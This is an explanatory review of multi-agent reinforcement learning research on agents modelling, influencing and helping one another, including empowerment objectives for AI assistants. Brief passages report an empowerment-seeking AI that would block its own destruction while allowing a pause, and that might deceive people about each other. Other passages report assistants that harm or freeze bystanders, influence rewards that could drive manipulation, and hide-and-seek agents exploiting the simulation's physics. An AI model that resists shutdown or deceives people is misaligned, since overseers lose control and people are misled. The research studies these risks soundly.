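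4. About 10 million games later, the hiders used the preparation time to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.
5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto it and rode it to the shelter. The simulation allowed this because an agent could push itself along even when it was standing on a box that it was holding.
6. The hiders locked all the boxes before building their shelter.

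The researchers had expected the fourth phase to be the last. They call the process an autocurriculum, a term from earlier work by Leibo and colleagues. In an ordinary curriculum, a teacher chooses harder problems as the pupil improves, but in an autocurriculum the agents create them for each other, because each new skill on one side makes the other side's old strategy less useful. For example, once the seekers could climb ramps, a shelter without a roof no longer protected the hiders, although the rules had not changed.

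Baker and colleagues present this as a sign that competition could produce open-ended growth, but they accept that hide-and-seek would probably not go beyond these six phases. Progress through the phases also depended on scale. The agents took about 32 billion steps to reach the fourth phase, and runs that learned from much smaller batches of experience never reached it. Fewer phases appeared when the layouts varied less.

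### What the hiders knew about the seekers

A hider that locks the ramps before the seekers can move may be anticipating what they will do, or it may just have a habit. Hiders that locked ramps did better in millions of earlier games, and training strengthens whatever does better, so the hider's network need not represent the seekers' intentions at all. One could distinguish these explanations by introducing seekers that plainly cannot climb and seeing whether the hiders stop locking the ramps.

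The agents in the main experiments shared a single network, so the same network learned both to hide and to seek. A hider could in principle have used what the network had learned about seeking to model its opponents, as Cannell expects a capable AI to do. But agents with separate networks also went through all six phases, though more slowly, so sharing a network was not essential.

Teamwork is equally hard to interpret. Hiders often brought one box each to the building site. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes in the preparation time than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. The hiders may have predicted which box a teammate would take, or they may have gone to the nearest box that nobody was holding, which requires only what they could see at that moment.

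The researchers tested the trained agents on five new tasks, but none measured whether an agent could predict another. The closest one tested memory for things out of sight. The agent watched six boxes move left or right until a wall hid them, and the researchers trained a classifier to read from the agent's memory how many had gone each way. An agent that keeps track of hidden opponents should do well at this. Agents from hide-and-seek did slightly worse than agents trained with a novelty reward.

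### Competition against novelty rewards

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the same world with novelty rewards and no game. The agents' behavior depended on what counted as a new state. When only the boxes' positions on the floor counted, the agent moved around and pushed the boxes a great deal. Agents moved the boxes much less when the state also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or when it included everything that one to three agents could observe. Almost any small movement probably produced a new state in these cases, so the agents had little need to push anything. When the state included everything the agents could observe, random network distillation did slightly better than rewards based on counting visits to each state.

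OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, concludes in a summary for general readers that competition is a more scalable way than novelty-seeking to produce skills that people would recognise as useful. Hiders built shelters, while novelty-seeking agents pushed boxes around with no apparent aim. On the five new tasks, however, the advantage was small. Agents from hide-and-seek did somewhat better than the others on three tasks and slightly worse than novelty-seeking agents on the counting test. They also learned to build a shelter around a given object more slowly than agents with no previous training, even though they had built shelters for millions of games.

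The comparison is also limited as evidence about whether curiosity leads agents to model each other. The researchers judged the novelty-seeking agents mainly by how far they and the boxes moved, which does not measure what the agents had learned about each other. The agent was alone in two of the versions. The comparison left out learning progress, the best reward in Kim and colleagues' later experiment. Hide-and-seek shows that novelty rewards can fail to give agents much interest in a complicated world, but not that curiosity cannot lead to models of others.

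### From one game to many tasks

Hide-and-seek ran out of new problems because it was a single game. DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, offered a vast range of tasks, some with other agents present. *Emergence of Collective Open-Ended Exploration from Decentralized Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Bornemann, Nisioti and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting agents as quick to adapt to tasks they have never seen. AdA, the DeepMind agent that kept acquiring new abilities for about a month, followed in 2023. Quick adaptation does not show whether an agent models its co-players, so it is at most indirect evidence of such modelling.

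Bornemann and colleagues point out that agents in both projects trained with frozen copies from a population or older versions of themselves, so their co-players' habits were fixed. Bornemann's team instead trained two agents at the same time, with separate networks and no shared information except a common reward.

The two agents moved around a flat world of connected rooms. Each episode had a chain of three subtasks, such as finding and activating landmarks, combining two objects or carrying the right object to a machine. Nobody told the agents what the subtasks were, so they had to find out by trial and error. Training of this kind is called meta-learning because, over many episodes, the agents learn how to learn within a new one. When either agent completed a subtask, both received a reward at every remaining step.

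One agent could complete any of the training tasks alone, but two could be faster. If there were two landmarks, for example, the agents could each look for one. After 750,000 episodes they solved over 70% of the task chains. They did equally well with objects of unfamiliar shapes and colours, and could handle chains of six subtasks and new tasks that required coordination.

The agents did best when they trained together in half the episodes and alone in the other half. When they always trained together, one became much more skilled than the other. Both received the reward no matter which one earned it, so the weaker agent's training often reinforced actions that had contributed nothing. The solo episodes reduced the gap in skill and made the pair much better as a team.

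The improvement in teamwork came from episodes with no partner, which makes it hard to treat as a sign of better models of a partner. Remembering which combinations its partner had already tried would help an agent explore efficiently, but Bornemann and colleagues inferred the agents' collective strategies only from their success and from videos. The agents also had a shared task reward. The experiment shows that independent learners can coordinate across many problems, but it does not establish what they know about each other.

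### Curiosity and shared reward in a mixed-motive world

In a short experiment, curiosity did little to help agents cooperate when their interests conflicted. Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, compared several kinds of reward in groups of five agents. In their main test, a game called Clean Up, agents earn points by eating apples. The apples grow only if agents clean a distant river, which earns no points. Everyone does better if some agents clean, but each would rather leave it to the others.

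All the agents received points for eating apples, and the researchers added different rewards to these points. Curious agents received a bonus for errors in predicting their next observation. The predictor used the agent's current view and its own action but not its neighbours' upcoming actions, so an erratic neighbour would have raised the bonus. Another group received a reward for influencing what other agents did, and each agent in it had an explicit model of the others' actions for this purpose.

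A third group could see how many points the others were getting, which real agents often cannot. The program gave each member a target for the balance between the others' points and its own, expressed as an angle:

$$\arctan\!\left(\frac{\text{average points of the others}}{\text{own points}}\right).$$

An agent lost reward when the actual angle was far from its target. At 45 degrees, the other agents' average reward equals the agent's own. In the most successful group, the targets averaged 75 degrees, at which the others' average reward is almost four times the agent's.

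These strongly altruistic agents scored much higher in Clean Up than any other group. Curious agents did only slightly better than agents with no added reward, and about as well as those with a reward for influence. A group's total score correlated strongly with the amount of cleaning it did (0.88). In both the altruistic and the curious groups, three agents mainly cleaned and two mainly ate, but the altruistic agents were better at their jobs. Curiosity may therefore have helped agents divide the work without making them good at it.

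Xiang and colleagues do not report how accurately any of the agents predicted the others. The most cooperative agents did not need to infer the others' rewards, because the program supplied them. The designers also had to choose the right degree of altruism for each world. In Harvest, where apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them, the best targets for a mixed group averaged 15 degrees instead of 75, and the differences between most of the methods were small.

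The result is weak evidence against curiosity, because Xiang and colleagues trained their agents for at most a million steps. The hide-and-seek agents needed about 30,000 times as many to reach their fourth phase. An interest in others that takes a long time to develop would not have appeared in Xiang and colleagues' experiment.

### Feeding without a reward

Agents can also come to help each other without any reward. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which thousands of agents live on a 100-by-100 grid where plants grow. Each agent has a small neural network that doesn't change during the agent's lifetime. An agent with enough energy can produce a single offspring, which receives a copy of the parent's network with small random changes. The world never restarts, and the program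 never scores an agent's performance. An agent's network spreads only if the agent and its descendants survive and reproduce.

A newborn has 65 units of energy. An agent uses 0.1 units per step at rest and 1.1 when it acts, so a newborn that acts constantly without eating dies after about 59 steps, before it becomes an adult at 100 steps. An agent can give 20 units, the energy in one plant, to an agent directly in front of it. The giver gains nothing, and the question was whether parents would evolve to feed their young anyway.

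Biologists have a standard condition for this, known as Hamilton's rule. A tendency to help should spread if

$$rb > c,$$

where $b$ is the benefit to the recipient, $c$ is the cost to the helper and $r$ is how closely the two are related. Here $r$ is almost 1, since the offspring is nearly a copy of its parent. Feeding should therefore spread when the energy is worth more to the child than to the parent. Taylor-Davies and colleagues varied this by making life harder for the young, for example by letting them get less energy from each plant.

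Feeding evolved, and agents fed each other more in worlds where being fed lengthened an infant's life more. To find out whether parents favoured their own young, the researchers compared the share of feedings that went to the giver's offspring with how often the agent in front of another was its offspring. If offspring received 60% of the feedings but were in front only 50% of the time, for example, parents were feeding them selectively and not just because they were nearby. Selectivity also rose with the benefit of being fed, though less clearly. Across all runs, selectivity accounted for about 71% of the variation in the amount of feeding.

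The agents needed little information about each other to do this. The program marked which agents in view were infants and which were the viewing agent's own offspring. The networks had no memory and chose each action from the present view alone, so they could not have learned a particular neighbour's habits. The researchers did not test whether the agents modelled each other, but a simple reflex, such as "feed the marked agent in front of you", would be enough to explain the behaviour.

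In a further experiment, the researchers removed the mark that identified an agent's own offspring. This weakened the link between the benefit of being fed and the amount of feeding. Placing newborns at random on the grid, instead of next to their parents, weakened it much more. When families stay close together, an agent that feeds whichever infant is nearby will often feed its own offspring, even if it cannot recognize them.

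## Training with rewards for influencing, predicting or helping others

Agents with a general drive may take a long time to become interested in each other, or may never do so. Some researchers have therefore given agents an intrinsic reward for influencing their co-players, predicting them or giving them more options. Because this reward builds in some of the modelling of others, the experiments cannot show that such modelling emerges from a general drive. They are better evidence about how agents use a model of others once they have one.

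### A reward for changing what others do

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for having a causal effect on its co-players' actions. They add this influence reward to the task reward with adjustable weights. Suppose agent $k$ acts and agent $j$ can respond. The program calculates $k$'s influence in four steps:

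1. It finds the probability of each action $j$ might take, given what $k$ did.
2. It replaces $k$'s action with others that $k$ could have taken, and finds $j$'s probabilities in each case.
3. It averages these probabilities, giving more weight to actions that $k$ was more likely to take. The average describes how $j$ would behave if it took no account of $k$.
4. It measures how far the probabilities from the first step differ from this average.

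With several co-players, the program adds up the differences:

$$c^k=\sum_{j\neq k} D_{KL}\Big[\,p(a^j\mid a^k,s^j)\;\Big\|\;p(a^j\mid s^j)\Big].$$

Here $a^k$ and $a^j$ are the actions and $s^j$ is what $j$ observes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, is zero if two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. Suppose an agent turns left or right equally often, and its partner copies the turn nine times in ten. The agent's reward is then 0.53 bits for each turn. If the partner ignores the agent, the reward is zero.

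On average, this reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Jaques and colleagues therefore describe it as a social form of empowerment, in which the agent gains control over what another agent does.

They tested it with groups of five in Clean Up and Harvest, the two apple games described earlier. In their versions, an agent could also fine another agent 50 points, losing 1 point itself. The table shows each group's total reward at the end of training. The agents in the second row come from earlier work. They lost reward when their points differed too much from the group's, so they had to see each other's points.

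| Reward added to the points for apples | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 485 |
| Penalty for unequal points | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, read from the co-players' networks | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, estimated with the agent's own model of the others | 392 | 588 |

All three influence rewards worked better than the apple reward alone in both games. Each worked better than the inequality penalty in one game and worse in the other, so none of them is clearly the best method.

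In the basic version, the program read the co-players' probabilities directly from their networks, and only some of the agents received the influence reward. In one Clean Up group, the reward led the only agent that received it to move only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stand still. Its neighbours could then tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their own view.

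In the last row of the table, which is the most relevant to other-modelling, each agent had an additional network that learned to predict the others' next actions from their previous actions and its own view. The agent could then predict how the others would have responded if it had acted differently, and so calculate its influence on them. It counted only its influence on agents in view, because its predictions about them were more reliable. Unlike the basic version, this one needs no access to another agent's network.

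Jaques and colleagues also trained agents that had the predictive network but no influence reward. These agents collected more than agents without the network, and agents that also had the influence reward, which depended on the network's predictions, collected even more. Learning to predict others therefore seems to have helped a little by itself, perhaps by improving the features the agents used for their own decisions.

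### Influence without benefit

The formula does not depend on whether the co-player gains from being influenced. An agent that drives others away from the apples changes their actions just as much as one that leads them to food. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents could use influence uncooperatively, and that the result may depend on the environment and on the weight given to the reward.

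They also ran a small test in which one agent starts inside a closed box. A second agent can open the box or eat apples, which never run out. Agents with only the apple reward never opened the box after training, whereas agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. A freed agent can respond in more ways, which gives the other agent more to influence. The reward therefore favours keeping a co-player able to react, but it doesn't protect the co-player's interests.

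According to Jaques and colleagues, Guckelsberger and others gave a video-game opponent a related reward for control over the human player's next state. They also rewarded the opponent for reducing the player's empowerment, to make it a better adversary. The reward for control mostly made the opponent stay close to the player.

Influence through messages may be safer, because a listener can ignore messages that don't help it. In that version, the influence reward trained only the choice of messages, and the listener learned to act from its apple reward alone. Across 100 combinations of settings and random starts, agents that responded more to messages tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Harvest. But the agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that sent misleading messages would have lost its influence. Jaques and colleagues note that this might not happen in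 a single encounter, such as a sale between strangers.

A group's total can also be high when some members do badly. Harvest groups scored very well when one agent never learned to eat, because the others had more apples and the apples grew back more easily. The researchers excluded those runs. They also trained agents to raise the whole group's reward directly. In Clean Up, these agents never found a solution that scored more than 20 points and gave every member some reward. The influence agents still scored higher when the researchers weighted the totals by how equally the group shared its points, which is better evidence of cooperation than the totals alone.

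### A reward for predicting beliefs

A reward can also depend on how well an agent knows what others believe. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) began by making each agent's beliefs explicit. They used the true answers to train part of each agent's network to answer set questions about the world, such as which of two landmarks was the target. They also trained the network so that the rest of its internal information was statistically independent of these answers, to stop the agent from bypassing them.

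Each agent then predicted the other agents' answers, including wrong ones. Its reward was

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{error}\big(\hat b^{(i)},\,b^{(i)}\big),$$

where $b^{(i)}$ is the belief of agent $i$, $\hat b^{(i)}$ is the prediction of it, $K$ is the number of agents and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added reward. This gives the agent a reason to seek situations in which others' beliefs are easy to predict. Oguntola and colleagues hoped that it would learn to observe the others or communicate with them. Keeping them ignorant might work too, since it is easy to predict the guess of an agent that has seen nothing.

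They tested the reward in a game of deception. Two "good" agents receive information about their distance from a target landmark, while an adversary has to work out from their behaviour which landmark is the target. The good agents score well if one of them is close to the target and the adversary is far from it. The table shows each side's average score over five training runs, where higher is better.

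| Who earned the belief-prediction reward | Good agents' score | Adversary's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and no agent had explicit beliefs | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| Nobody, but all agents had explicit beliefs | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| The good agents | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| The adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

The reward helped whichever side had it and harmed the other. Good agents with the reward sometimes swapped landmarks, which may have misled the adversary, and an adversary with the reward moved more decisively. This supports the earlier point that a model of others can help agents compete as well as cooperate.

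Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary because they come from one simple game. The method also needs access to every agent's explicit beliefs during training. The trained agents can act without this access, but nobody could supply the same information about people.

### A reward for meeting others

An agent that sees only part of its world may rarely meet its partner, which makes the partner hard to learn about. *Social Motivation for Modelling Other Agents under Partial Observability in Decentralised Training* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an agent can fail to learn about its partner. The agent may move to an empty area, where its predictions are accurate because nothing happens. Or it may learn the parts of its task that don't require a partner and never learn to model the partner.

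They found that giving agents a network for predicting their partner did not by itself make them meet the partner more often, so they added a reward that grows with the number of recent steps in which the partner is in view. In the adaptive version, this reward carries more weight when the agent's task reward falls or when it predicts its partner badly. The idea came from psychological evidence that people seek more information about others when they feel they are losing control.

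The main test was a game in which two agents must each go to the landmark of their own colour. Neither can see its own colour, so each relies on the other's message. The learning agent played with partners from a fixed set of ten trained agents and had to discover how they interpreted messages.

| Model of the partner | Added reward | Team reward | Typical probability given to the partner's actual action |
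|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | −17.72 | – |
| No | Meeting | −17.66 | – |
| Yes | None | −17.39 | 29% |
| Yes | Novelty | −17.26 | 31% |
| Yes | Prediction error | −17.26 | 30% |
| Yes | Influence | −17.18 | 33% |
| Yes | Meeting | −16.82 | 43% |
| Yes | Meeting, with adaptive weight | −16.64 | 42% |

(The percentages convert the prediction errors that Nguyen and colleagues report into probabilities.)

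Meeting the partner gave almost no benefit unless the agent had a model of it, and the model was of limited use without a reward for meeting. An agent with both the model and the reward predicted its partner much better, and the team did better. Most of the team's gain came from the partner reaching its own landmark more successfully, which suggests that the agent had learned to send messages the partner would understand. This is fairly good evidence that a better model can improve cooperation, at least when both agents want the same result. The results also suggest that general novelty rewards do little to improve such a model, although the best predictions, at 47%, came from combining rewards for novelty and meeting.

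Nguyen and colleagues then used a foraging game in which some apples took two agents to collect and others took only one. The partners ranged from selfish to fully altruistic. With an altruistic partner, the meeting reward improved both agents' results. With a selfish partner, it helped the agent most when there were plenty of apples that one agent could collect alone. The researchers attribute this to the agent recognising a selfish partner early and hurrying to collect as much as it could. If they are right, the agent used the same kind of knowledge to cooperate with altruistic partners and compete with selfish ones.

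### Helping without knowing the goal

The altruistic pendulum showed that a program can raise another agent's empowerment when programmers supply the formula. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers to do something similar by learning. A helper assists another agent, called the leader, by increasing the leader's choice. In the simplest version, choice is the number of different states the leader could be in after $n$ steps:

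$$DC^n(s)=\big|\,\text{range}(S_{t+n}\mid s_t=s)\,\big|.$$

The range contains every state that could occur given how the leader behaves. The helper can increase the number of these states by opening a door, without knowing what the leader wants on the other side. A second version replaces the count with the entropy of the leader's later state. The calculation holds the helper's own actions fixed, since otherwise the helper could raise the score just by moving around. The helper can estimate these quantities by watching what happens. Unlike empowerment, they don't require it to know all the leader's available actions or to have a simulator of the world.

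The first test environment was a small grid where the leader wanted an apple. In one layout, only the helper could open a door, by standing on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later rewards opened it. In another layout, the apple was at the end of a corridor, and some helpers that looked only a short distance ahead blocked the entrance. A corridor offers few moves, so keeping the leader out preserved its options, but it also kept the leader from the apple. A longer horizon solved the problem here, but the researchers had to choose the right setting.

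The other two environments were too complex for this calculation, so Franzmeyer and colleagues used a shortcut, the entropy of the leader's next action:

$$IC(s)=H\big(\pi_L(a\mid s)\big),$$

where $\pi_L$ is the leader's policy. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper rewarded only for the leader's choice eventually did about as well as a supervised helper, which received the same reward as the leader.

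In a game of tag, three helpers tried to protect a leader from three pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader 7.55 times per episode without helpers, 6.94 times with supervised helpers, and 2.87 times with helpers trained to increase the leader's choice. The last group probably did better because the leader's choice changed at every step, while the supervised helpers received a useful signal mainly when a pursuer caught the leader. The result shows that choice can be an effective training signal, but not that it is a better goal than the leader's own.

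With this shortcut, a helper gets more reward when the leader is undecided, so it could in principle benefit from making a clear decision harder. If a leader has five possible moves and is equally likely to make any of them, the entropy of its choice is 2.32 bits. If it is 90% certain of one move and the rest are equally likely, the entropy is only 0.67 bits. Franzmeyer and colleagues also computed the leader's choice directly from its network in the two larger environments, so these helpers did not have to learn to predict the leader in order to calculate their reward.

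*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the same approach to language models that help people write code. The method trains the assistant to write the longest continuation to which another language model assigns a high enough probability. Predictable text involves few decisions, so the assistant might write the standard opening of a file and stop where the programmer has to choose how to store the data. The assistant doesn't need to infer what the programmer is trying to build.

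### Bystanders

The helpers in the game of tag protected the leader by getting in the pursuers' way. An assistant can do the same to people who are not chasing anyone. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang and colleagues studied an assistant that serves one user while a bystander goes about its own business nearby. They measure effective empowerment, which is the information that an agent's actions actually carry about its later state, without the maximisation in the usual definition. The bystander's disempowerment is

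$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A).$$

Here $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps discounted. The trained assistant is $\pi_A$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference assistant, which acts at random in the experiments. If the bystander's total is 30 bits with the trained assistant and 40 with the random one, the trained assistant has disempowered it by 10 bits.

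Their theorem concerns actions that help the user but reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least a certain amount. The bystander ends up disempowered if the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant does, and the extra losses exceed everything the bystander gains from the assistant's other behaviour. For example, ten additional actions that each remove 0.2 bits outweigh gains of 1.5 bits elsewhere. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, and it doesn't predict which assistants will take such actions. But it does show that an assistant can harm a bystander without having a hostile aim or any interest in the bystander.

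To measure how often this happens, the researchers built Disempower-Grid, a set of 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, earn a point and get a new goal elsewhere. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. In every layout, they trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach the current goal. The table shows how often the assistant disempowered the bystander.

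| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The generator always starts the user where boxes can trap it, so these rates don't indicate how common the problem would be in ordinary surroundings. Both columns use the same layouts, so the difference between them shows that the harm depends on the objective as well as the layout. That difference is statistically clear only for the two assistants that can move any box.

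The assistants disempowered bystanders in several ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In a third case, the bystander started out shut in a corner by a box, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed to go to that corner. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box by accident.

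Surprisingly, the ability to freeze the bystander made the assistant that pursued the user's goal far more harmful, but not the one that sought to empower the user (last row of the table). Yang and colleagues suggest that this follows from how the program estimates the user's empowerment. It tries each possible first move for the user, lets all the agents move at random for the remaining steps, and records where the user ends up. The assistant's reward is therefore calculated as if the bystander will move at random, which they think removes the incentive to freeze it.

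This explanation seems incomplete, because random behaviour made it worthwhile to jam the other switch on the staircase. The difference may be that a randomly moving bystander rarely blocks the user within the three steps that the program looks ahead. The real bystander walks purposefully to its goals and may cross the user's path repeatedly. Those delays reduce the reward of an assistant that is rewarded when the user reaches a goal, but hardly affect an assistant rewarded through the imagined futures. If this is right, an inaccurate model of the bystander kept the assistant from freezing it, and a better model might give the assistant more reason to do so.

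The choice of reference may also have lowered the 27% figure. An assistant that acts at random and can freeze the bystander will presumably do so sometimes, so the trained assistant is compared with a worse alternative than in the other rows.

### Empowering several people at once

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues tested the sum of the two in 110 other layouts. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

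A plain sum also allows an assistant to take everything from one person if others gain enough. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a way of combining people's power that limits this. They first measure how well each person could attain each of many possible goals. If $C_g$ is the person's chance of attaining goal $g$, with a discount for delay, that person's power is

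$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

They suggest $\zeta = 2$, which favours reliable options. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while one who has four goals but only a 50% chance of attaining each has 0 bits. The power of the whole group is

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and $\xi$ sets how strongly the measure protects those with the least.

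Suppose $\xi = 1$ and two people have 1 bit each, so $P = 0$. If an AI took away one person's last choice and raised the other to 10 bits, a plain sum would rise from 2 bits to 10. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, $P$ would fall slightly below zero, and no gain for the second person could make up for the first person's loss.

This protection weakens as the group grows. With three people and $\xi = 1$, the AI could justify taking one person's last choice by raising the other two from 1 bit to a little over 2 bits each. To rule out such trades when a million others stand to gain, $\xi$ would have to be about 20. The AI would then give the least powerful people almost complete priority. Someone still has to choose between allowing such trades and giving the least powerful this much priority.

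Evidence that an AI can learn from such an objective is limited. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a simulated robot on a small grid where a locked door kept one person out of part of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Because only one person was present, the experiment could not test whether the robot would treat several people fairly.

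The method also relies heavily on a model of people. The robot must predict what each person would do for every goal they might have, including their mistakes and what they expect of others, though it doesn't need to know anyone's actual goal. In the 2025 experiment, the robot learned to make these predictions from a simulated person whose decision-making the researchers had specified.

Heitzig and Potham expect some good behaviour from such an AI. In simple mathematical examples, it asks for confirmation before carrying out a command that may be a mistake and avoids offering people more options than they can handle. It also usually lets people pause it but prevents them from destroying it, because they would then lose its help permanently.

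Heitzig and Potham also expect that the AI might deceive people about each other. Two neighbours who each expect the other to cheat may both do badly, and an AI could increase their power by falsely telling each that the other is trustworthy. An AI with a good model of what people believe about each other would be better at this. They suggest penalising the AI for any gap between what people expect of each other and what it predicts, which would give it a reason to share its predictions.

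## Tests of what trained networks represent about their partners

Researchers who reward agents for influencing or predicting other agents usually decide in advance which part of the network will model the partner. Other researchers have trained agents on an ordinary task, without designing the reward or the network to produce such a model, and then examined the inside of the network for information about the partner.

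### Probes and their baselines

The usual tool is the linear probe introduced earlier. Suppose an agent's memory consists of 128 numbers that change at every step, and the researchers want to know whether these numbers reveal the partner's skill. They let the trained agent play many episodes with partners whose skill they know, and record the memory $h$ each time. They then fit a set of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each skill level $k$. The probe's answer is the level with the highest score

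$$s_k = w_k\cdot h + b_k.$$

The agent's network doesn't change during this process. Finally, the researchers test the probe on episodes they left out of the fitting. The probe is deliberately simple and can only weight the numbers and add them up, so if it succeeds, the agent's network must already have largely extracted the fact. A more powerful probe might compute the partner's skill itself from a raw record of what the agent saw.

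A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If one answer is right 99% of the time, a probe can score 99% by always giving that answer. A second probe, trained on random numbers, measures the accuracy possible with no information from the network. A third, trained on the network's input, shows whether the fact was already just as easy to read there.

### Reading where the others are going

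In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), Matiisen, Labash and colleagues studied three agents that had to cover three landmarks between them without colliding. At each step an agent received its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. After training the agents, they recorded 4,000 episodes and trained probes to predict from one agent's network which landmark each of the others would finally cover.

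Probes of the first of the network's two hidden layers identified the other agents' destinations correctly 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Probes of the second hidden layer and the raw input were less accurate, and probes of the network's output did no better than chance. So the first layer made some information about the destinations easier to extract than it was in the raw input.

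The information the probes decoded may not have been much like a goal. These networks had no memory, and their input did not include the others' velocities, so an agent could not tell which way its partners were moving. The probes still beat chance from the first step, so they must have relied on where everyone stood, which is often a good guide to who will go where. An agent's own plan would help too. If it is heading for landmark A and all three agents end up at different landmarks, each of the others must be going to B or C, and a guess between those two is right half the time.

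With the standard training method, each agent developed a favourite landmark. In one run, one agent went to the same landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three, so a probe could predict its destination by always giving the same answer. To get a meaningful result, Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the order of the agents in every episode, so that no agent could rely on a particular partner's habits, and probed the agents trained this way.

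Having favourite landmarks also made the agents work poorly with unfamiliar partners. The researchers replaced two of the three agents with "Sheldon" agents, each of which always goes to the same landmark. In the run just described, the team covered all the landmarks in 78% of episodes when the remaining agent's favourite was left free, but in only 2% or 5% when one of the other two was. With the agent's usual partners, the figure was 48%. The agents had apparently learned a particular division of the landmarks rather than how to find out what a partner intends. Agents trained with shuffling did about equally well with familiar and unfamiliar partners.

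### A cook with fast and slow partners

Training with varied partners is an obvious remedy. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with many partners in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two cooks make and serve soup. The learning agent had a memory of 128 numbers and earned a reward for every soup delivered. Early in training, it also earned rewards for putting onions in the pot and starting to cook. It received no reward for predicting its partner, and no part of its network was designed to do so.

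The partner could prepare ingredients or serve soup, and the researchers set its speed at each job by making it wait between actions. The waits were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in testing, which gave new combinations of speeds. The learning agent had an extra action that told the partner which job to do. An agent that used this action well would assign the onions to a partner that handles them quickly but serves slowly.

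Agents trained in this way made more soup with unfamiliar partners than agents without a memory, and more than agents that had trained with only one partner. They also matched partners to jobs better. To find out what the agents' memories contained, the researchers compared three kinds of training:

| Partners in training | Can the agent direct its partner? | How well probes read the partner's speeds |
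|---|---|---|
| Many | Yes | Best |
| One | Yes | Less well |
| Many | No | Worst |

Each kind of agent played with 46 partners in five kitchens, with 20 episodes recorded per combination. One set of probes predicted how fast the partner handled ingredients, and another predicted how fast it served, both using the agent's memory averaged from the start of the episode up to a given moment. At the start, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers, as expected, since the agent had not yet seen its partner act. Accuracy then rose during the episode for all three kinds of agent.

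The probes were trained on 16 of the 20 episodes for each partner and tested on the other four, so the training data included every partner's combination of speeds. The result shows that the agent's memory distinguishes these partners in new episodes with different starting positions. It is weaker evidence that the memory represents speed on a general scale that would also apply to a new partner.

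In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a 600-step episode. The first partner was fast with ingredients and slow at serving, and the second was the opposite. Soup production recovered after the change, and the agent moved the new partner to the other job. The agent's memory also shifted from states typical of episodes with the first kind of partner to states typical of episodes with the second. About half of its training episodes had included such replacements, at unpredictable times, so training had prepared it for a change of partner.

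### Why giving orders mattered

The most important finding, in the last row of the table, is that agents that met many different partners but could not direct them encoded less about those partners than agents that had trained with only one partner. An agent that cannot choose its partner's job has less use for knowing which job the partner does faster.

The learning agent's own speed mattered in a similar way. Mon-Williams and colleagues made it wait two steps between actions because a faster agent had less reason to model its partner and learned to act the same way with every partner. A slower agent had trouble learning to cook at all. Modelling therefore appeared in a fairly narrow range of conditions, where the agent depended on its partner and could compensate for the partner's weaknesses.

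The middle row is harder to explain, because an agent that has only ever had one partner has no reason to learn to tell partners apart, yet probes could still partly recover partners' speeds from its memory. Some of this information is probably a by-product of tracking other things. A slow partner leaves the pot empty for longer, so a memory that keeps track of the pot will also contain some information about the partner's speed. The agent's own orders may be another source. If it usually tells quick servers to serve, a probe could predict the speed from the order stored in memory. The probe would then be detecting a consequence of the agent's decision rather than the knowledge behind it.

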